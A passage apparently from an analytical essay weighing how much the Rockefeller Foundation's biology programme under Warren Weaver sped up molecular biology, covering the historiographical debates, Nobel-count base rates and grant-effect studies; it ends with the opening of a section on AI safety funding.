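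Weaver's main evidence, besides the number of future Nobel laureates he had supported, was a letter that Delbrück sent him in 1967. Delbrück testified "very strongly and unambiguously" that he could hardly have made his contributions to biology without the Foundation's encouragement in 1937 and its support until the mid-1940s. Rees finds such comments hard to assess but thinks this is one of the most persuasive. The circumstances support Delbrück's claim, since in 1937 he was a physicist in Nazi Germany and few other funders would have paid for him to learn genetics. But Weaver was more likely to hear from scientists who had done well on the Foundation's money, and had reason to write warmly, than from those he had refused. Delbrück also could not know whether someone else would have built up phage research in his place.

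Kohler, writing in 1976, paid less attention to the discoveries and explained separately why the Foundation chose biology and why it created Weaver's job, which he called "manager of science". He considered the choice of biology a historical accident that depended on Weaver's preferences and on what excited scientists at the time. He traced the job to an older hope among American reformers of the early twentieth century that expert managers could run institutions in the public interest. The Foundation's leaders extended this hope to science, which they regarded as a national resource.

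Others had tried to create a similar role, including the astronomer George Ellery Hale, who wanted the National Research Council to find promising research and pass government money to individual scientists. The plan failed because Hale would not accept enough accountability for the money and the government preferred to run its own laboratories. Kohler suggests that Weaver did better partly because he officially represented neither the government nor the scientific profession.

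It is questionable how new or lasting Weaver's role was. Kohler notes that Walter Fletcher was doing something similar at Britain's Medical Research Council around the same time, and that in America the role remained confined to the large foundations. The Foundation's choice of field was accidental, and it could easily have spent the 1930s on forestry instead. Even then, biology might have developed in much the same way, only more slowly, because many biologists and chemists already wanted the methods that Weaver paid for.

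Kohler sees a clear scientific effect in biochemistry, which already existed as a discipline. By the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists, many of whom came out of the programme, knew how to use isotopes and ultracentrifuges and combined organic chemistry with an understanding of how living bodies work. Kohler left the detailed evidence for a separate study, but the claim is modest and Schoenheimer's group at Columbia fits it well.

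Kohler's *Partners in Science* (1991) went further in playing down the scientific problems themselves. The philosopher García Deister, in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011), quotes him as saying that Weaver mainly wanted to help people who worked across disciplines, and to organise the projects, schools and networks that made them productive. Kohler was studying the partnership between patrons and scientists and deliberately paid little attention to laboratory work, so his book is a better guide to how the Foundation operated than to what its money achieved. For example, his chart of projects shows the one at Utrecht ending in the early 1940s, although the Foundation supported it until 1957.

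### Techniques without a discipline

In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the view that the Foundation had been central to the rise of molecular biology. According to García Deister, she accepted that it was one of the steadiest funders of biology between 1930 and 1960 and that it sped up the study of life at the molecular level. But she denied that this made it important to the emergence of the discipline in the 1960s, writing that its contribution there was more apparent than real.

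Part of the case is that government grants had already reduced the private foundations to a minor role by the time most of the new institutes opened.

Abir-Am also argued that Weaver chose able scientists, with a talent for administration, and paid them to apply the tools of physics to biology because this promised quick progress. She called the result the "colonisation" of biology by physics, since physicists brought their instruments and, with them, gained authority over how biologists should work.

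Weaver would have objected to part of this. In a 1949 letter he warned against mistaking the new biology for "mere gadgetry" and promised that it would help solve the problems of cancer, polio and the food supply. But he thought biologists had a lot to learn from physicists. According to Rees, Weaver complained during his Wisconsin years that the biological literature lacked really good ideas and had little of the intellectual ferment of physics.

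The colonisation argument implies that biologists became junior partners, and the programme's joint projects offer a rough test of this. At Utrecht the physicist Ornstein worked with the microbiologist Kluyver. In 1935 Tisdale reported to Weaver that the biologists had at first felt lost in Ornstein's laboratory, and the physicists just as lost in the biology, but that they now got on very well. Kluyver had thought he knew something about accuracy until he saw how constantly Ornstein checked his light sources. On accuracy, then, the physicist did set the standard. But the project continued for sixteen years after Ornstein died in 1941, and similar work at Chicago suffered when it had no biologist. Physicists may have had more prestige in these projects, but they needed the biologists, so "colonisation" seems too strong.

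The argument about timing is more convincing, because Weaver had largely left others to fund permanent posts and institutes. The proposed institute at Cambridge would have been an exception, but the Foundation refused to pay for it.

*Social Studies of Science*, the journal that had published Abir-Am's article, printed four replies and her answer in 1984. (García Deister dates them to 1982, but the volume she gives, 14, is the one for 1984.) Ditta Bartels asked in her title whether the funding policy had been a success or a failure. The answer depends on Weaver's aim, which was to get biologists to use the methods of physics and chemistry. By 1945 many of them did. He had not set out to build a discipline, so not building one would hardly count as a failure.

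Robert Olby's reply, "The sheriff and the cowboys", is about Weaver's support of Astbury and Pauling. The Foundation's grants mostly let Astbury do more of what he was already doing, but they helped draw Pauling into studying proteins. Abir-Am's distinction between techniques and a discipline is hard to maintain in Pauling's case, because Watson and Crick copied his way of building models and became leaders of the discipline.

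The other two replies raised a larger objection. John Fuerst argued that physicists had defined which problems molecular biologists would study, as well as supplying tools for old biological problems. Edward Yoxen held a similar view, set out most fully in a 1982 essay. He thought the Foundation had selected measurable phenomena common to all organisms and organised grants around them, and that this had changed what biologists would accept as an explanation. If a biologist described a problem in terms of molecules, solving it became a matter of experiment and measurement. Yoxen saw the result as a scientific "establishment" that put large resources into a few central problems and rewarded researchers for specialising.

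Abir-Am answered that Fuerst and Yoxen had confused the Foundation's philosophy with its policy. The officers did hold a slightly old-fashioned belief that physical science could explain life, but in practice they turned it into a plan for transferring techniques and did not impose a theory. She also warned against "deterministic sociology", by which she meant treating a funder's policy as enough to explain how a whole discipline arose.

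The grants mostly support her on this point. Weaver funded projects ranging from hormones to fruit flies, and that range does not look like a coordinated effort to solve a few problems. Yoxen's account may better fit the 1950s and 1960s, when many laboratories were competing to decipher the genetic code, but by then governments were paying for most of the work.

Abir-Am's position has a different weakness, in that a discipline may consist largely of techniques. Greslehner (2023), in *"Molecular Biology"—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?*, quotes the philosopher Richard Burian, who finds no central theory that holds molecular biology together. Burian thinks a huge collection of techniques unites the field, along with the habit of explaining organisms by detailed molecular mechanisms, and he compares it to car repair rather than Newton's mechanics. If he is right, a funder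 that spread those techniques helped make the discipline, even if it created no professorships.

But techniques alone cannot have been enough to establish the field. Greslehner also quotes the view that molecular biology had a strong identity perhaps only for about fifteen years after the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, when the name referred to a recognisable set of concepts, projects, tools, institutions and people. Biologists had most of the tools well before then, but the concepts and institutions came later, mainly from other sources.

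### Did the Foundation set the direction?

Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), gave the Foundation a much larger part than Abir-Am did. She argued that molecular biology arose from systematic efforts by leading scientists and their sponsors, who steered biology towards a shared vision of science and society. She studied the Foundation together with Caltech, where the vision included the hope that biologists would learn enough about people to control their behaviour.

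Weaver's papers contain plenty of evidence for such a hope. Besides asking about breeding "superior men", Weaver wrote in a January 1933 paper, quoted by Kohler, that he wanted science to bring people into "a more accurately adjusted and a happier relationship" with modern civilisation. A year later he asked whether people could learn enough about their own vital processes to "rationalize human behavior". Mason used similar language in public.

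These statements are hard to connect to what scientists did. Weaver was asking anxious trustees for money and had good reason to promise social benefits. Someone who cared chiefly about controlling behaviour would have fought to keep sex research and hormones in 1937, but Weaver gave them up quite willingly. Beadle's work on bread mould and Perutz's on haemoglobin crystals would also have looked much the same whether the patron wanted to reform society or was simply interested in biochemistry.

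Kay could fairly reply that it doesn't matter whether Weaver meant what he told the trustees. If they paid for the programme because they hoped for a science of human behaviour, that hope helped to cause it. This seems right for the first two years, when Weaver still depended on the link with Gregg's psychiatry. The trustees' hope does more to explain why the programme had a budget than how scientists spent it.

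The claim that the Foundation influenced the direction of research doesn't depend on the claim about social control. Pauling and Beadle presented their fifteen-year plan to the Foundation as an attack on the central problems of biology. The plan centred on proteins, and Weaver agreed that they entered into nearly every vital process. The scientists and their sponsor shared a view of where biology should go, but biology only partly went that way, because the field became known for its work on nucleic acids. The Foundation's influence on the direction of research therefore seems strongest at Caltech before about 1950, and weaker for the field known as molecular biology in 1965.

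### The operon

Fuerst, Yoxen and Kay all assumed, in different ways, that the Foundation and its advisers had identified the great problems of biology and then paid scientists to solve them. García Deister tested this assumption on the discovery in Paris of the operon, a group of genes that a cell switches on and off together.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk, but it makes the proteins it needs for this only when lactose is available. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute, proposed how the switch works:

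1. A regulatory gene, which they called *i*, makes a substance called the repressor.
2. When there is no lactose, the repressor attaches to a site called the operator and keeps the neighbouring genes *z* and *y* from working.
3. When lactose enters the cell, it inactivates the repressor, which leaves the operator.
4. The cell can then use *z* and *y* to make the proteins that handle lactose.

Jacob and Monod published two versions of their model of gene regulation because they could not yet tell where the repressor acted. The operator was part of the DNA in one version, while in the other it worked in the rest of the cell, after the gene's information had left the DNA. By 1963 they had settled on the first, which is still accepted. They shared a Nobel Prize with their colleague André Lwoff in 1965. Many textbooks and histories treat gene regulation as one of the problems that molecular biologists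 set out to solve.

García Deister shows that Jacob and Monod had set out to do other things. Jacob worked in the institute's attic on viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria. Monod, who moved to the ground floor in 1954, studied how bacteria start making an enzyme when they meet a new food. The two men used different bacteria and talked mostly when they met in the corridors. In the late 1950s they realised that a dormant virus and an unused enzyme might have the same explanation, because in both cases something was keeping genes silent. Jacob made the comparison the theme of a lecture in 1958. Gene regulation only then became a definite problem they could attack together.

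The problem was not on Pauling's list in 1945, so the Foundation could not have planned the solution. Even in 1961, at a meeting on regulation at Cold Spring Harbor, researchers had trouble distinguishing the control of genes from the control of enzymes that a cell had already made.

The Foundation's help in Paris took the form of equipment, which it supplied to Monod's department in the mid-1950s. Its grants were especially welcome because French institutions mostly wanted biology to serve medicine. Jacob's methods for studying bacterial genes also owed a good deal to the phage group, whose members travelled back and forth between California and Paris. García Deister concludes that Abir-Am was right about techniques but did not go far enough, because anyone who rejects the view that the Foundation was central should also reject the idea that molecular biology advanced by working through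 problems set in advance.

This is convincing for the operon, but less so for the whole field. In 1936 Muller was already asking physicists and chemists to find out what a gene is and how it copies itself, and biologists stated the problem of the genetic code several years before Nirenberg and Matthaei found the first triplet. Some of the founding problems were therefore quite definite before anyone solved them. But neither example shows that the Foundation chose the problems, because Muller was a geneticist describing his own science and the coding problem arose from the discovery of the double helix.

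### The claim that Weaver created the field

Recent writers on science policy have returned to a view close to Weaver's own. Eric Gilliam writes in *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation* that the Foundation "helped bootstrap" molecular biology. The person who shared the essay on a forum for people interested in progress went further, writing that Weaver "basically created the field". Philanthropy Roundtable makes a similarly strong claim, that the Foundation established the field almost singlehandedly.

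Gilliam emphasises how early the money came. He writes that scientists who moved into molecular biology from physics or biochemistry in the mid-1940s still considered the move a gamble. This is a good reason to think that other funders would have hesitated. It is also evidence against the idea that Weaver had created a discipline, because people who join an established discipline can normally expect to find jobs in it, and after twelve years of grants these scientists apparently could not.

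He also says that in 1933 the division began to fund quantitative biology "at the expense of all other scientific areas". Weaver was moving the division in that direction, but vital processes received only 26 per cent of its money that year.

Gilliam argues against attributing the programme's success to luck, because Weaver succeeded again when he moved money into agriculture, which eventually led to "miracle rice". Two successes are better evidence of good judgement than one, though Weaver also backed Wrinch and Rashevsky. But good judgement doesn't show that the funding had a large effect, since a funder could correctly identify every future discovery and still change nothing if it funded only work that would have gone ahead anyway.

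The Rockefeller Foundation now offers Weaver as a model to other funders. Its guide says he aimed to start a new scientific field that could become self-sustaining, and that such a clear goal makes it easier to decide when to withdraw. But Weaver's first plan covered most of natural science, and his criteria for choosing a field did not mention making it self-sustaining. The guide probably credits him with a goal that became clear only after the field had succeeded. Histories of the operon similarly credit Jacob and Monod with pursuing a problem they had not yet seen.

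### Verdicts on the four effects

The evidence for the programme's influence is strongest for techniques, and even its main critic accepts that it spread them. Ultracentrifuges and tracers were still rare in biology when the Foundation began paying for them. Companies and governments would have made most of these methods common by the late 1950s anyway, but the programme gave a few dozen laboratories a head start of perhaps five to ten years. It also trained people who could use the machines when they became cheap.

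The programme very likely made a good deal of work on proteins, metabolism and phages happen sooner. Delbrück and Perutz are the best individual examples, since both had lost or were about to lose any other means of doing the work. Rivals often came close to making the same discoveries, but the Foundation had supported Perutz as well as Pauling, and Beadle as well as Kühn, whose work Butenandt built on. These races are therefore little evidence of what would have happened without the Foundation. The case that the programme sped up research is much weaker for the double helix and the genetic code, since other funders paid for most of that work.

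Abir-Am was mostly right about the programme's role in establishing the discipline, because governments provided most of the secure posts and institutes. After Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France in 1958, his government set up a research agency that asked Monod and his colleagues to advise on a national programme in molecular biology. Abir-Am's phrase "more apparent than real" is still a little harsh, because several leaders of the new institutes had done their early work on Foundation money. Without the programme, governments would probably still have founded institutes after 1953, but they would have had fewer experienced people to staff them.

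The Foundation influenced how biologists worked more than what they studied. It drew particular scientists towards biology, Pauling above all, and made physical methods more attractive to biologists who needed money. But Weaver was pushing biology in a direction that many biologists already favoured, and Avery, Watson and Crick did more than he did to bring about the later turn from proteins to DNA.

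## What Nobel counts and funding studies show about cause

In the late 1960s George Beadle listed eighteen people who had won Nobel Prizes between 1954 and 1965 for work connected with molecular biology. Fifteen of them had received help from the Rockefeller Foundation. According to Rees, Weaver thought the timing mattered more than the number, because the help had come on average more than nineteen years before the prize.

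People still cite the Nobel count as evidence that the Foundation created the field. *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation* uses it to answer the objection that anyone can fund scientists who are already famous. Laureates of that period were often in their forties, so many of them would have been in their twenties nineteen years before their prizes.

William Ashworth gives a higher figure in a 2026 profile of Weaver for the Linda Hall Library. He writes that the Foundation supported all but one of the eighteen and that Weaver handed out all the money. Ashworth gives no source, and he also says Weaver began choosing projects in 1921, eleven years before Weaver joined the Foundation. Fifteen is the safer number because Rees took it from Weaver's autobiography.

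Beadle was not a neutral counter. He had won a Nobel Prize in 1958 after years of Foundation grants, so he was presumably one of his own fifteen, and he contributed to Weaver's book *U.S. philanthropic foundations* (1967). His count could still be right, but it depends on what he accepted as help, which could include a fellowship, a research grant or a share in a laboratory's equipment. Weaver also had no part in some of the earliest help. Beadle first went to Caltech in 1931, the year before Weaver's appointment, on a fellowship that the Foundation financed and the National Research Council awarded.

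The nineteen-year average wait partly reflects how slowly Nobel committees work. The Foundation took a real risk on Perutz, who was an unknown student when it began paying him in 1939 and won his prize in 1962. But Pauling was already one of the best-known chemists in America when his first grant began in 1932, and his 22-year wait would raise the average just as Perutz's did.

The choice of years works against the Foundation because Delbrück and Luria won in 1969, too late for the list. Avery never won, so a count of laureates leaves out the most important discovery about genes in the 1940s.

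### The missing base rate

Fifteen out of eighteen is 83 per cent. Whether that is high depends on the base rate, which is the share of equally able non-winners in the same fields who had Foundation money.

The odds ratio compares the two groups. Among Beadle's laureates, the odds of having had support were 15 to 3, or 5 to 1. If half of the comparable scientists had support, their odds were 1 to 1, and the ratio is 5. If four-fifths had it, their odds were 4 to 1, and the ratio falls to 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25.

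| Share of comparable scientists with support | Odds ratio if 15 of 18 laureates had it | Odds ratio if 17 of 18 had it | Chance of 15 or more among 18 picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 5 | 17 | 0.4% |
| Two-thirds | 2.5 | 8.5 | 10% |
| Four-fifths | 1.25 | 4.25 | 50% |
| Nine-tenths | 0.6 | 1.9 | 90% |

With a base rate of four-fifths, a random selection of eighteen good biologists would match or beat Beadle's count half the time. The odds ratio from the table is also sensitive to small changes. Moving two people from one column to the other, as Ashworth's version does, more than triples it.

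The nearest thing to a wider count is Breidenbach's *Rockefeller's Other Pipeline*, a list for Philanthropy Roundtable. He found 47 laureates who had significant Rockefeller support before their prizes and 14 who had it only afterwards. Eighteen of the 61 won in the 1950s and 1960s, when 74 people won the prizes in chemistry and medicine, which suggests that about 24 per cent of such laureates had Rockefeller connections. Against that base rate, Beadle's fifteen would look extraordinary.

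The list is too incomplete to use that way. Only nine of its laureates won between 1954 and 1965, so it must miss at least six of Beadle's fifteen. Pauling, Beadle and Tatum are all absent. It also includes people with very weak connections, such as the chemist Lars Onsager, who was a visiting professor at Rockefeller University in the year before his prize. Laureates in general are also the wrong comparison. Two chemistry laureates of 1963, for example, worked on plastics, so it isn't surprising that Weaver hadn't funded them.

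Indirect evidence suggests that the base rate of Rockefeller funding was high. Kohler found that before the war, American academic scientists had few patrons besides the large private foundations. The Rockefeller Archive Center counts more than 1,000 fellows whom the Foundation supported through the National Research Council over thirty years, and Weaver's officers also visited hundreds of laboratories. An ambitious experimental biologist in America in 1938 was therefore likely to receive Rockefeller money. The base rate for first-rate people in these fields was probably between a half and four-fifths, though this is a guess. That range would give an odds ratio between 1.25 and 5.

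Other funders publish similar lists. The National Science Foundation had counted 178 laureates among its grantees by 2008. Research Corporation for Science Advancement's *Nobel Laureates* lists 44, starting with Harold Urey, who won in 1934 but received his grant in 1938. A large funder that operates for long enough will have laureates among its grantees, and several funders can count the same laureate.

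### Picking winners

Suppose there are 100 biologists, of whom 20 are outstanding, and five of the 20 will win Nobel Prizes with or without a grant. A foundation with good judgement funds 16 of the outstanding biologists and 24 of the rest. On average, it will have funded four of the five winners, or 80 per cent, compared with 40 per cent of all the biologists. The foundation can truthfully report that it supported most of the winners years before their prizes, even though its grants had no effect on who won.

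Weaver's officers were trying to pick scientists who would succeed. DNA from the Beginning's *One gene makes one protein* reproduces a 1936 diary entry in which Frank Blair Hanson, Weaver's deputy, called Beadle a "man to watch". By then Beadle had already done the eye transplants with Ephrussi that made his name. Hanson was right about him, but a scientist so obviously promising may have done well without the foundation's support.

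The nineteen years show that the Foundation usually funded scientists before they were famous, but a list of laureates would look the same whether it picked people who would have succeeded anyway or helped them succeed. Distinguishing the two requires looking at what a particular scientist would have done without the funding.

In a 1967 letter, Delbrück at least addressed the question of cause directly, saying he doubted that he could have made his contributions without the Foundation. But he was grateful to the Foundation and was writing thirty years later. His oral history, *How It Was* (1980), is better evidence because he describes his alternatives.

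In Berlin, Delbrück worked as a theoretical physicist for Lise Meitner and studied genes on the side. To lecture at a university he had to pass a political assessment at an indoctrination camp. He went twice and was too outspoken both times, and he saw that a university career was closed to him. Then an officer from the Foundation's Paris office called to find out what Delbrück, a former fellow, was doing, and suggested a year in London on population genetics. Delbrück said he would rather go to Pasadena, and the officer agreed "without batting an eyelid". Meitner and Otto Hahn had to guarantee that he could have his job back.

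So without the fellowship he would most likely have stayed in Berlin, at least for a while, as a physicist who did biology on the side. The fellowship ran out after war began in 1939, and he lived for several months on money borrowed from friends. The Foundation then pointed him to a post at Vanderbilt University and paid half of his $2,500 salary, on the understanding that he would have half his time for research. Its share, $1,250 a year, was less than a fifth of a typical project grant.

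Emory Ellis also provides a rough control for Delbrück's case. When Delbrück arrived at Caltech, Ellis had already isolated a phage from Los Angeles sewage, taught himself to count phages, and obtained something like a growth curve. After a year of joint work, Ellis went back to tumours in mice, apparently because his fellowship required cancer research. Delbrück, who had come to study flies, stayed with phages, and the Foundation let him change organism and renewed his fellowship. One pair proves little, and Delbrück may simply have cared more about phages, but the comparison suggests that the fellowship's flexibility mattered as well as the money.

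It is harder to say whether someone else would have built up phage research. Delbrück credits Luria with pushing for the summer course that recruited newcomers. He also recalls that in 1942 he, Luria and Thomas Anderson saw under an electron microscope that phages have heads and tails, and later learned that Helmut Ruska had already published the same finding in Germany. Others would have studied phages anyway, but a group that used the same few phages and treated them as models of the gene would probably have taken several more years to form.

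His rescue is clearer evidence for the Foundation than for Weaver's programme, because the officer found him by checking up on former fellows, which the Foundation could have done without concentrating on any field. It did help that by 1937 nobody at the Foundation thought it strange for a physicist to learn genetics.

### The Rockefeller Institute and Leeds

If Weaver's method was important, places that didn't use it should have done worse. The Rockefeller Institute is a good test because it had Rockefeller money but let senior scientists choose their own problems. In *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (2002), Hollingsworth compared about 200 research organisations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. He found that the Institute, despite its small size, had more major breakthroughs in biomedical science than any other organisation in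 the twentieth century.

His definition is broader than Beadle's because it includes other major prizes, such as the Copley Medal that Avery received in 1945, and people who came close to winning a Nobel Prize. He also studied laboratories with high reputations but few breakthroughs to see what set successful laboratories apart. The main features were freedom to make appointments and start new lines of work, a moderate variety of sciences, frequent contact among the scientists, and a leader who could see where research was going.

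One reason for caution is that Hollingsworth gave full credit to every organisation where part of a discovery took place, which favours places that many good scientists passed through. He also did not measure breakthroughs per dollar. The Institute could attract outstanding people, so its record has the same selection problem as the Foundation's.

Avery's work is still a serious problem for the view that biology needed Weaver's plan. Avery was a doctor who studied the bacteria that cause pneumonia. In 1928, Frederick Griffith injected mice in London with live harmless bacteria and dead virulent ones, and recovered live virulent bacteria whose descendants were also virulent. Something in the dead cells had changed the heredity of the living ones. Avery's laboratory spent much of the next sixteen years identifying it.

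Colleagues first produced the change in a test tube, and then with an extract that contained no whole cells. Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty grew bacteria in batches of up to 75 litres and removed the protein and sugars from the extract, which left only about 10 to 25 milligrams of white fibres per 75 litres. Enzymes that digest protein or RNA did not affect the fibres' ability to transform bacteria, but preparations that break down DNA destroyed it. In 1944 they reported that the active material was DNA.

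Philanthropy Roundtable says that the discovery launched a new era in genetics. That era was slow to begin because some biochemists suspected that a trace of protein was responsible for the effect. One of the main doubters, Alfred Mirsky, also worked at the Institute. Many biologists were not convinced until 1952, when Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase labelled phages with radioactive phosphorus and sulphur. Most of the phosphorus, which marked the DNA, entered the bacteria, while most of the sulphur, which marked the protein, stayed outside.

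Both Rockefeller approaches therefore contributed. A laboratory free to follow a medical puzzle for sixteen years found the answer, and the phage group, which the Foundation had helped to start, did much to persuade people of it. Avery's group also checked its material with an ultracentrifuge and electrophoresis, which Weaver's division was helping to spread elsewhere, though the Institute would have had such instruments anyway. But an officer who followed Weaver's 1930s priorities would have had no particular reason to fund pneumonia research, and a three-year grant would have expired long before the result.

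European centres with no Rockefeller connection are hard to find, which suggests that the base rate of Rockefeller support was high. The Pasteur Institute had several connections, according to Breidenbach's entries. André Lwoff went to Heidelberg and Cambridge on Foundation fellowships, Jacques Monod visited Caltech on a Rockefeller grant in 1936, and the Foundation gave Monod's department $50,000 in 1954. Cambridge had a connection through Perutz.

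Leeds is a better comparison, because two groups there studied wool with different funders. The Foundation paid for much of Astbury's X-ray work at the university. The wool industry's research association employed Archer Martin and Richard Synge, who worked out the principle behind paper chromatography in 1941 and won the chemistry prize in 1952, two years before Beadle's list begins. Chargaff and Sanger both relied on the technique, so the wool firms probably did as much for molecular biology, unintentionally, as the Foundation's grants in the same city. This example is a poor basis for policy, because it was chosen in hindsight and most trade laboratories produced nothing comparable.

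### What happens to scientists who just miss a grant

Economists now have larger samples and can sometimes compare people who received a grant with similar people who did not. None of the studies below covers Weaver's grants, so they can only show which effects are plausible.

Some of the comparisons are fairly crude. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022) cites work that found recipients of Danish research council grants were twice as likely as rejected applicants to become full professors. Some of that gap must exist because the council chose better applicants. The article also cites evidence that high scores on a first NIH application predict who will keep winning grants, as one would expect if reviewers can recognise ability.

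Studies that adjust for such differences tend to find smaller effects. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* covers people who applied for NIH postdoctoral fellowships between 1996 and 2008. A fellowship raised the chance of later winning an NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and of winning the standard grant for independent researchers by 4.6 to 6.1 points. On those figures, roughly one fellowship in twelve to sixteen led to an NIH research award for someone who would not otherwise have won one.

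Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, studied a case closer to Delbrück's, in which training might change someone's profession. During the Vietnam War, young American doctors competed for a few years of research training at the NIH, which also kept them out of the regular draft. The study follows 3,075 applicants and compares those who took part with others who passed the first screening but were not selected. Participants were about twice as likely to take up research-focused posts, and the kind of research they learned at the NIH continued to shape their work, so a short time in the right laboratory can evidently redirect a career.

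A grant's effect also depends on what other funding is available. American scientists who narrowly miss an NIH grant usually find other money and publish almost as much as those who narrowly win one. In Russia after 1991, by contrast, public funding for science had collapsed when the financier George Soros gave emergency grants to Soviet scientists. For those near the eligibility cutoff, a grant more than doubled their publications and kept many of them in science.

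Weaver's grantees in the 1930s were somewhere between the two. American universities still paid professors' salaries, but other research money was scarce. One would therefore expect his grants to have had larger effects than an ordinary NIH grant has today, and the largest effects on people like Perutz and Delbrück, who had lost their income or prospects.

### Long grants and tolerance of failure

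*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) examined whether the terms of a grant affect what scientists do with it. It studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that funds selected biomedical scientists for at least five years, usually renews their funding once, and lets them change direction. The standard NIH grant typically ran for three to five years, paid for a specified project, and was hard to renew after a failure.

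"Incentives and Creativity" compared how the work of 73 Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigators changed over time with that of 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. It gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the investigators. HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39 per cent, and the number among the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The investigators also published 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers less cited than anything they had written before their appointment. They also took up newer topics, which is consistent with taking more risks.

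The comparison is imperfect because HHMI chooses its investigators carefully, and no statistical adjustment can capture everything its judges see. HHMI also gives them more money and prestige, and prestige attracts citations and good students. The rise in flops suggests that prestige doesn't explain the whole result, because prestige alone should have reduced them.

This is good evidence for patient funding, but Weaver's usual three-year project grants looked more like the NIH model than HHMI's. His longer commitments to Astbury, Perutz and Caltech, and the loose grants of the 1950s, were closer to HHMI's. Scientists can also ignore the terms of a grant. In 1980 NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop the riskiest of his three projects, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of the grant on it anyway, and the work won him a Nobel Prize in 2007.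 Weaver's grantees were probably as free to do this, since his officers visited often but did not run the research.

### Few large grants or many small ones

Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed the debate over whether to give large sums to a few scientists. Most of the arguments in the 92 papers they examined closely favoured spreading money more widely. A substantial share of the empirical studies found that results level off or rise more slowly as grants get larger. In a Research Professional News article about the review, they conceded that the results were not clear-cut and that many of the studies had weaknesses.

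Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, tracked 12,720 researchers in Quebec over about fifteen years. As a researcher's funding grew, each extra dollar brought fewer additional papers and citations, and the best-funded researchers did not stand out on either measure. The study is correlational, and well-funded researchers may do more expensive work, so it can't establish what would happen if Quebec redistributed the money.

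*The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics in life science and medicine* (2023) is the most relevant of these studies to a new field. Ohniwa and colleagues looked for keywords that were about to become common in the scientific literature and checked which Japanese grant-holders used them early. Researchers with larger grants used more of these keywords. But for a given amount of money, grants of under five million yen a year (some tens of thousands of dollars) produced the most, and schemes open to people without outstanding records did better than elite ones.

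Weaver funded a narrow range of fields, but within them he gave modest sums to many laboratories. His typical grant of $6,700 a year was worth about $100,000 in 2007 prices, while the average standard NIH grant in 2007 was $225,000 before overheads. The research on grant size supports Weaver's practice more than it challenges it, though it does challenge Rose's policy.

None of these studies reports a threshold that would justify concentration, meaning a funding level below which results stay near zero and above which they jump. But most of them could hardly have found one for a whole field, because they compare individual scientists in countries where universities already employ them, journals publish their work and companies sell the instruments. If molecular biology needed a minimum number of trained people and working ultracentrifuges before much could happen, Quebec had passed that minimum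 long before 2005. Even the Japanese study concerns new topics within an established science.

Testing for a funding threshold in new fields would require data on many young fields with different amounts of funding, including those that died out, and a way to account for funders' preference for promising ones. Some of this data exists for Denmark. Madsen and Aagaard (2020), in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, found that a small group of researchers and a very narrow set of topics received a large share of the money. They suggested reasons for this concentration but did not measure whether the favoured topics then grew rapidly.

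### How many years earlier

Any estimate of how much time the programme saved rests on judgement, but an upper limit is easier to find. Weaver's grants began in 1933, and by 1946 American and British government money was arriving, along with cheap isotopes and physicists looking for peaceful work. If nobody had done any of the preparatory work before the war, the delay might have been about thirteen years. The programme probably saved less time than that, because Svedberg, Morgan, Bernal, Avery and many others had done a lot of this work with other funding, and postwar governments could spend much faster than Weaver had.

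The double helix is the best discovery to try this on because the work that led to it is well known. The delays in the table are guesses that assume the Foundation did not fund biology after 1932, but the war and the government money came as they did.

| What Watson and Crick needed | Where it came from | Likely delay without the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that genes are DNA | Avery's group; then Hershey and Chase | None for Avery; perhaps two or three years for the phage experiment |
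| The proportions of the bases | Chargaff, with chromatography and largely US government money | Little or none |
| Good X-ray pictures of DNA | King's College London, mostly on British government money | Up to two years |
| Model-building and the theory of helices | Pauling, and the groups in Cambridge that competed with him | Two to five years |
| People who wanted to solve the problem | The phage group and physicists leaving war work | One to four years |

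These delays would have overlapped, so the discovery would have been held up only by the longest one, probably the delay in Pauling's approach to building models. Even that approach may not have been essential. Rosalind Franklin was drafting a paper with two helical chains in March 1953, before she knew of Watson and Crick's model, and she or someone else might have worked out the pairing of the bases within a year or two. The discovery of the double helix would probably have been delayed by one to four years, and possibly not at all.

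Other lines of work depended on the Foundation more. Without its support, Perutz might have given up haemoglobin in 1939, and few people would have taken on such an unpromising molecule, so the first protein structures could easily have come five years later. Phage genetics would probably also have been delayed by a few years. Deciphering the genetic code would have been delayed less, because Nirenberg and Matthaei worked in a government laboratory with methods that were widespread by 1961.

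A reasonable estimate is that the Foundation's funding brought forward the takeoff of molecular biology as a whole by two to five years. Less than one year would mean that almost everyone the Foundation supported was replaceable, which is hard to believe of Delbrück and Perutz. More than eight years would mean that the new government money after 1946 took a very long time to produce anything.

That range compares the programme with no Foundation support for biology. If the Foundation had instead spent the same money on fellowships across all the sciences, the difference would be smaller, perhaps zero to three years. Fellowships brought Ephrussi and Delbrück to Caltech, and Luria and Tiselius also held them. A general scheme would have missed some of the physicists whom Weaver's officers persuaded to take up biology, and it would have paid for few ultracentrifuges.

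## Who pays for AI safety research, 2015 to 2026

AI safety research is work on preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by pursuing unintended goals or through people's misuse. It includes technical work, such as testing AI models for dangerous behaviour, and research on how governments and companies should control the technology.

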